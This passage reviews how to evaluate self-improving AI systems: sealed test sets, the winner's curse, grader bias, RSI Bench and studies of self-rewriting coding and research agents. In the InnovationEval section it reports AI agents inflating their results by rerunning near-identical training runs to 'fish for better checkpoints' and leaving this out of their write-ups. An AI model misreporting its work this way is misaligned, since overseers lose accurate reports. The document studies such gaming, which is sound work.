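One null control shuffles the scores before they reach the loop, so that it cannot pick out good candidates. A capable model may still write a better prompt from the task description alone, so the sealed gain from this run measures what the proposer contributes without selection. To measure how much gain the pipeline reports when nothing has improved, the developer can restrict the proposer to edits that cannot matter, such as changes to a comment that the system never reads. If the system's answers vary between attempts, the selection score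 will still rise, but the sealed gain should stay near zero. A clear sealed gain suggests a fault, such as a longer time limit for the final version.

A gain on one benchmark can be real even if it doesn't appear on a second. For example, a glossary of question types can help a system sort questions without helping it do arithmetic. The second benchmark shows how broad a claim the developer can make.

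### How many sealed tasks are enough?

Hu and Tang measured how well a small sealed set corrects a loop's own report. They took the version each loop had reached after 19 generations and compared several estimates of its gain with its gain on 300 other held-out tasks. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate, in points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection tasks | 64 | 256 |
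|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 sealed tasks | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 32 sealed tasks | 64 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 64 sealed tasks | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 sealed tasks | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For loops with 16 selection tasks, using 64 sealed tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large for most claims, because the average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points. Part of it comes from sampling error in the 300 comparison tasks. The figures in the column for 16 selection tasks fit a variance of about 0.17 per task, which gives the 64-task estimate alone a standard error of about 5.2 points. Its 95% interval extends about ten points either side, so a typical gain would not be distinguishable from zero. With 300 sealed tasks, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. Detecting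 a five-point gain with 80% power would take about 540 sealed tasks.

A small sealed set adds little to a single run that already has a large selection set. With 256 selection tasks, the loop's own score had a smaller typical error than a score from even 128 sealed tasks. But the loop's score was still 1.8 points too high on average, and averaging over many runs would not remove that bias. It would reduce the error in the sealed scores, provided each run had its own sealed tasks.

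### A certain product from an uncertain method

The prompt that gained 10 points on 500 sealed tasks is almost certainly better than the one it replaced. Scoring it repeatedly would make that even more certain, but wouldn't show what the loop usually produces.

Suppose the developer reruns the loop four times from the same start, and the sealed gains are 1, −2, 4 and −1 points. The average over all five runs is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 2.2. With only five runs, the 95% interval is wide, from −3.6 to 8.4. The developer can use the first prompt with confidence but can't claim that the loop tends to improve prompts. If someone reports the first prompt because it did best of the five on the sealed tasks, its sealed gain tends to overstate the true gain, which is the winner's curse again. Choosing among the five prompts on the final-selection tasks avoids this.

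Hu and Tang's arithmetic runs show the same contrast in real data. Re-scoring a final instruction changed its accuracy by about 0.7 points. The gains from eight reruns of the greedy loop with 16 selection tasks had a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. A developer who only re-scored one instruction would have missed almost all of that variation.

Chen and colleagues therefore require at least two complete reruns, each with its own sealed result, before anyone claims that a loop works repeatably. They also ask researchers to state what they averaged over. In Hu and Tang's study, each seed drew new selection tasks, so the spread includes luck in that draw. Reruns on one fixed selection set would show only how results vary with that set held fixed. Reruns can't remove luck that they all share. If the starting version happens to do badly on the 500 sealed tasks, all five gains will be too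 large.

### SIREN: testing the choice without repeating the search

Rerunning a search is expensive. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a cheaper method called SIREN, which keeps the finished search fixed and repeats only the final choice. The quantity they ultimately care about is the performance of a "tune-then-deploy" procedure, meaning the expected score on new tasks of whatever version a search returns for a given budget. This differs from the score of the one version that happened to win. SIREN estimates the last part of that procedure:

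1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of versions.
2. Score every version on a pool of tasks that the search never used.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Give each version a weight based on its score on one half, then take the weighted average of the scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

If version $k$ scores $s_k$ on the first half, its weight is

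$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_\ell/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the top scorer. The result is the expected score of a developer who picks one version at random with these probabilities.

SIREN computes the interval by bootstrapping over tasks, without rerunning the search. Each task affects the estimate directly when it is in the half used for testing, and through the weights when it is in the other half. SIREN adds these two effects for each task, subtracts the average total, multiplies the result by a random number from a normal distribution, and sums over tasks. It repeats the random draws 2,000 times, and the spread of the sums gives the interval.

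The intervals are valid for large pools if the tasks are independent draws and a small change in the scores changes the weights only slightly. Always picking the top scorer violates the second condition when two versions are nearly tied. In simulations of such ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the top scorer was always picked, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights. The intervals also don't account for how much the shortlist would change if the search ran again, because they are calculated with the shortlist held fixed.

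Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They used 11 models, four search budgets and two search methods, random search and MIPROv2. The shortlists had ten or six prompts, and the pools had more than 1,000 questions. The table shows how far three ways of reporting the result differed, in points, from a common reference:

| Subject and search | Top score on the whole pool | Winner on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
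|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, MIPROv2 | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, MIPROv2 | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reference uses SIREN's own weighting, averaged over 100,000 splits of the same scores, so SIREN's much smaller errors mainly show that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000. The other methods differ from the reference partly because they estimate a different quantity, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

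That difference is large because the experiments set $\tau$ to 1 while scores run from 0 to 1. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only $e^{0.1} = 1.11$ times its weight, so SIREN's figure is close to a plain average over the shortlist. The middle column gives each winner's score on questions that were not used to choose it, so most of its lead over the reference is probably a real advantage of using the best prompt. The gap between the first two columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better measure of the winner's curse. That gap may still be slightly too high, because choosing on the whole pool also finds better prompts.

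The choice of what to estimate can reverse a decision. On mathematics, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt. After a MIPROv2 search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, a slight loss, but winners chosen on one half of the data averaged 21.1% on the other half. The 21.1% is the relevant figure for a developer who intends to use the top-scoring prompt. Lowering $\tau$ would bring SIREN closer to selecting that prompt, but would make its intervals less reliable near ties.

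### How a sealed test can still mislead

Sealing the tasks does not remove a bias in the grader. Suppose a language model grades the answers during the search and gives long ones higher scores. The loop will select for long answers, and a grader with the same bias will also score them higher on the sealed tasks.

Chen and colleagues work out the size of this error. Let $b$ be the selection judge's bias toward a version, and let $\lambda$ be the share of that bias that the sealed-test grader also has. If the grader's remaining errors average zero, its score for a version is too high by $\lambda b$ on average. Subtracting the starting version's error from the final version's gives

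$$\text{expected sealed gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}).$$

The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so a larger sealed set makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. If every accepted change adds at least one point of bias and $\lambda$ is 0.5, ten accepted changes inflate the estimated gain by at least five points.

The developer can estimate $\lambda$ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled examples. Suppose two judges and a panel of experts grade the same answers. The selection judge finds a gain of 12 points, the sealed-test judge 9 and the experts 5. Relative to the experts, the selection judge overstates the gain by 7 points and the sealed-test judge by 4, so $\lambda$ is 4/7, or about 0.57.

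Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Judges from other families accepted the same wrong answers. If the loop can edit its own judge, scores from different rounds are not on the same scale, so a single frozen grader should score the starting and final versions.

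Near-duplicate tasks can inflate the sealed gain. If 10% of the sealed tasks are close copies of selection tasks, and the final version has memorised all of those answers while the starting version solved half, the sealed gain will be five percentage points even with no improvement on new tasks. The 12 TREC questions that Hu and Tang found on both sides of their split had identical wording but different identification numbers. Of the 144 TREC runs, 58 had used one or two of them, so the effect was negligible. A search for identical text misses reworded copies.

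Testing on the sealed set more than once gradually turns it into a selection set. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions on the same 500 sealed tasks and reports the best score. If the standard error is 1.8 points, as in the earlier example, and half of the noise variance is specific to each version, the winner will look about two points better than it is, on average. A developer who expects to test several times can divide the sealed tasks into batches and use one at a time, though each batch's score will be noisier.

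### Hidden tests run by outsiders

An outside evaluator can keep the test hidden from both the agent and its developers. In December 2026, Scale AI released RSI Bench, which tests how well AI agents improve parts of the process that builds AI models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. An agent receives a working baseline, up to 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and a validation script it can run any number of times. A separate grading environment then scores the submission on a hidden test.

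The score is how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes $(74-11)/(100-11) = 71\%$ of the gap. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

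Several features of RSI Bench match the replication protocol. Each model attempts every task three times independently, and its score is the average, so a single lucky attempt doesn't determine the result. Scores below the baseline count as negative. Before accepting a task, the organisers rerun the baseline to measure how much its score on the hidden tests varies, and check that the grader rejects a submission that changes nothing. The published averages use only the hidden tests, so they don't show how far the agents' validation scores overstated their progress.

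InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, compares what agents claimed with what they achieved. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper or could search the internet.

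Both agents reported inflated improvements. Fable 5's technique had no measurable benefit. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When the evaluators compared results at similar training times and excluded the gains from rerunning, the figure fell to 15%, and that remaining gain seemed to come from existing methods Sol had copied.

Much of the inflation came from selecting lucky runs. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show they recognised the effect, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Reruns are useful evidence only when the developer reports all of them, and neither write-up gave readers enough information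 to correct for the number of attempts.

The experiment covers a single research problem, which is no longer a fair test for newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the earlier models, but its method came from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It also searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Repeating the experiment fairly with newer models requires a technique published after their training data ends.

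## What evidence do published claims of self-improvement rest on?

A paper about a self-improving system might claim that the final version is better than the first, that the loop would succeed again, or that the system has become better at improving itself. A high final score, even on held-out tasks, is evidence only that the final version is better. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims and the evidence each needs. The "improver" in the table is the part of a system that produces the changes.

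| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the starting one | Scores for both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and a grader that doesn't share the loop's biases |
| Accumulating gains | The system keeps improving during the run | Scores for several successive versions on one fixed held-out set |
| Repeatable gains | The loop would improve the system again | At least two reruns of the whole loop, each with a held-out result |
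| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Results for both improvers from the same starting system, with the same budget |
| Compounding | The advantage of each new improver keeps growing | Several such comparisons over a stated period, with the total cost |

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better system on every rerun. Gains can also be real without accumulating much. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a loop that trains a model to read heart recordings. The model's error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the average gain was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when the model did worse on three of the benchmarks. Someone who tested only the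 final model would have seen a large gain and missed that the loop had nearly stopped improving the model.

### What 114 studies tested

To find out how often researchers provide this evidence, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that mention "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, the researchers had run a loop and reported the result. The table covers the 90 of those 114 in which the researchers call their own system recursive self-improvement.

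| Evidence in the paper | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% |
| Held-out results at several points in the run | 43% |
| Comparison with another method on a matched budget | 37% |
| Held-out results for two or more reruns of the loop | 22% |
| Null control | 19% |

Only six of the 90 studies had results at several points, reruns and a matched budget. Of the 36 studies without a clean test set, 14 used the test tasks to choose something, such as which version to report. Another five held out only part of the data, eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop, and nine had no test beyond the development tasks.

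The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding by reading each paper and answering 30 questions about it. A human coder then answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of the 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers were whose, sided with the human in 174 of those cases.

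The assistant's errors tended to make the studies look more rigorous. It recorded 66% of the eligible sampled papers as evaluating on unused tasks, and the third reader's decisions lowered this to 41%. Among the 22 sampled papers that call their system recursive self-improvement, the corrected figures are 45% for unused tasks and 14% for reruns. With so few papers, the 45% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 65%. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the remaining papers, but they again used AI assistance, and no human checked most of the answers. Among the 68 self-described studies outside the sample, the recorded rate of evaluation on unused tasks is still 65%, while reruns are rare by either count.

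A paper that claims only a better product doesn't need a rerun. The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but a comparison set of 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside the search, shows much the same pattern. A quarter tested reruns on separate tasks and a fifth matched budgets.

Researchers published both development and outside results in 26 of the 90 studies, and in 22 of those, some development gain shrank, vanished or reversed outside the loop. This proportion is not a failure rate, because a few of the disagreements concern a rival method or a rejected candidate, and researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when the difference is interesting. At least one case looks like the winner's curse. Athanor's developers re-scored 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later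 ones. If first scores were not biased, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

### Two coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench came from an 80-iteration run that took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues scored each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it could still edit code. If an agent solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two, they tested it on 140 more. They set the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in early runs. Each agent's final score includes its results on the tasks used to decide whether to test it further.

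The winner was the agent with the highest score, so its score is probably somewhat inflated, but this selection effect can't plausibly explain 30 points. If all 81 versions had been equally good, with independent errors, the top scorer would have scored about 16 points above its true ability on 60 tasks, or 9 points above it on 200. The main risk is that the agents adapted to the tasks they had failed, since each read the logs of its own failures before proposing a change.

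*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search allocates its resources. The system chooses which agent to modify by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a weak one early.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine calculates, for each agent, a success rate that the true rate exceeds with 99% probability given the results so far, and returns the agent for which this figure is highest. An agent that has solved all five of its tasks gets 46%, so it would lose to one that has solved 60 out of 100, which gets 48%. This guards against choosing an agent that was lucky on a few tasks. Among agents tested on the same number of tasks, the method still picks the one with the highest score.

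The table compares percentage-point gains on the tasks that guided each search with gains in later tests. Polyglot is a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, and SWE-bench Lite is a smaller collection of software bugs.

| System and search tasks | Gain on search tasks | Later test | Gain in later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 30.0 | All of Polyglot | 14.7 |
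| Darwin Gödel Machine, 50 Polyglot tasks | 24.0 | All of Polyglot | 16.5 |
| Same agent | 24.0 | SWE-bench | 4.5 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 500 SWE-bench tasks | 8.2 | 207 unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | 5.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence is the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, whose score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used to select it, rose from 14.2% to 28.9%. That gain is nearly four standard errors even without pairing. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only slightly higher there, at 30.7%. Polyglot has 225 tasks, including the 50 used in that agent's search. If the results on those 50 stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues re-scored the agents, this agent gained about 14 points on the other 175, so roughly ten of the 24 points it gained on the search tasks did not carry over. Its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench is small enough to be chance on a few hundred tasks.

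Zhang and colleagues also ran the SWE-bench winner with other language models on 200 tasks. The success rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lucky answers from the original model can't explain those gains, but a good fit to these particular tasks could explain part of them.

The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced a better agent than its initial one is weaker. The score on unseen tasks rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, which amounts to 11 more bugs fixed. That gain is roughly one to two standard errors, depending on how often the two agents' results differed. There is little sign of overfitting to the tasks used in the search. SWE-bench Lite includes 93 of those tasks, and the published totals imply a gain of about four percentage points on them, no more than on the unseen tasks.

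Wang and colleagues also compared their method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with two rivals under better-matched conditions than most studies do. All three methods started from the same agent, which solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and had up to 800 single-task evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA 50.0% before repeated errors cut its run short. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, measured on the same tasks that guided the search. They report one result per method, with no spread across reruns. On Polyglot the order was the same, with final scores of 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The evidence that the new method finds better agents is weaker than the evidence that it used much less computing time.

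### A research agent and four outside benchmarks

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. The agent works on tasks such as training a model or solving a programming-contest problem, with a fixed dollar budget for each. While it works, it sees only a public score. The loop then grades its final solutions on private data, averages several runs per task, and keeps a rewrite only if this grade beats the current agent's.

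The private grade affected which rewrites the loop kept, since about a quarter of the rejected ones had beaten the incumbent on the public score. But because the loop used the private grade to choose among rewrites, the tasks used to compute it form a selection set.

In the eight-day main run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more complete runs accepted two and four. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what a loop would accept on average from 99 useless rewrites, so the number of accepted changes is no evidence of progress. The rise in the grade is also hard to interpret. Luck alone would produce a rise of that size if single grades had a standard deviation of 0.03. Some of the rise may also come from a patch in the final agent, which fixes a scoring script that had failed every test case in one task whenever a single case failed.

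The outside benchmarks are much better evidence. The table shows average scores, with standard errors, for the starting agent, the incumbents after steps 47 and 85, and an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (10 contest problems) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
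| MLE-Bench (22 Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (18 research tasks) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (one forecasting task) | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The results are strong evidence that the final agent is better than the starting one. It beats the starting agent by more than three standard errors on each of the first three benchmarks. On weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, all three runs of the final agent found nearly the same large improvement, and at most one run of the starting agent came close.

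The starting agent was easy to improve on because it was a pared-down version of an older system and copied its whole history into every prompt, so some runs exceeded the model's context limit. The human-made agent is a harder standard, and the final agent's lead over it on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench is within about one standard error. The lead is clearest on ALE-Bench, where the human-made agent did no better than the starting one.

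Testing the agent from step 47 partly checks whether the gains accumulated. Most of the improvement had occurred by then. After that, the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, by 77 points or nearly three standard errors, while the other three scores stayed flat.

There is less evidence on repeatability. Srikanth and colleagues ran the loop three times, which is more than most researchers do, but published outside scores only for the run with the most accepted changes.

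The benefit also depended on the model running the agent. With larger budgets, the new harness helped three models on ALE-Bench. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, and the difference with the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, was within one standard error.

The loop kept some changes that had no effect. For example, the final agent includes a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored high by luck. The rule penalises each solution by its distance from the median of the top candidates, but this does not change the ranking. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution was chosen.

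### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Showing that a system has become better at producing improvements is much harder than showing that it has improved a product. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that gets better at fixing bugs also gets better at improving itself, because it uses the same skills to edit its own code.

Wang and colleagues found a loose link between the scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA use to pick parents and the best score later reached by each agent's descendants, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. Measurement noise lowers these correlations, so the true link may be stronger. Their own measure, which pools the results of an agent's descendants, had correlations between 0.51 and 0.87. But having successful descendants doesn't prove that an agent is good at making improvements. The descendants inherit the agent's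 code, so the agent may simply have been a good starting point.

The same ambiguity affects any single run. Write $g(s, I)$ for the average gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$. Showing that a later improver is better requires

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

for the same system $s$. In a run, however, the earlier improver works on the earlier system and the later improver on the later one.

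Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. A is hard to improve and B is easy, and it makes no difference which improver does the work:

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 (seen in the run) | 0.1 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.8 (seen in the run) |

The two improvers are equally good, but a researcher who looks only at the run sees the gain rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and may conclude that the improver has become eight times as good. Checking that A and B had the same score would not have revealed the mistake. A researcher can also underestimate an improver, because gains often shrink as a system approaches its ceiling, even if its improver is getting better.

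Rerunning a self-improvement loop does not show whether the improver got better. Chen and colleagues prove that if the system's state determines which improver works on it, any set of runs is equally consistent with an improver that never got better. To tell the difference, someone has to observe a pairing of improver and system that the runs did not produce, such as a later improver working on an earlier version of the system.

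Many researchers compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the original agent write all the modifications. That version improved quickly at first, then levelled off below the full system. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two loops soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison does not show that a later agent would edit the same code better than the original one.

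### The swap test

A swap test gives the earlier and later improvers copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then scores what they produce on held-out tasks. Like other comparisons of loops, it needs repeated runs.

Of the 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. A separate coder classified the comparison in each without seeing the earlier answers. Chen and colleagues then applied a strict rule that required everything except the improver to start out identical.

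| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method won in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, but most of those wins don't isolate the improver's contribution. The well-known earlier paper *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Its developers moved an evolved system to new tasks, but they moved the improver together with the agent it works on, so under the strict rule Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test.

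The four matched tests give some evidence that improvers can get better. STOP is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, including itself. Its self-improved version beat the original from the same starting solutions with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In the MetaRSI test, the original improver worked on one copy of a system and an updated improver worked on another. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, a difference of 2.3. If repeated runs of the same improver varied by three points, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 27 runs of each.

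In a third test, of a system called Sivia, a trained updater did better than the untrained one when both revised the same written skill. The grading in the fourth test, of a system called MASS, is a problem because language models judged the gains and one of the two outside judges had also generated the practice tasks. MASS's results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests.

AIDE² is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues do not claim a better improver. They did run a similar test, which they call an ignition test. The agent from step 47 and the human-made agent that had driven the original run each spent 50 steps improving the same step-47 agent, in three separate runs. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-made one. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-made one after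 about 40, but they call the result inconclusive.

With three runs on each side, the test could reliably detect only a difference more than twice the standard deviation between runs. It also scored the results with the same private grade that guided the loops, because testing every final agent on outside benchmarks would have cost too much. Even a clear difference would therefore have needed confirmation on held-out tasks.
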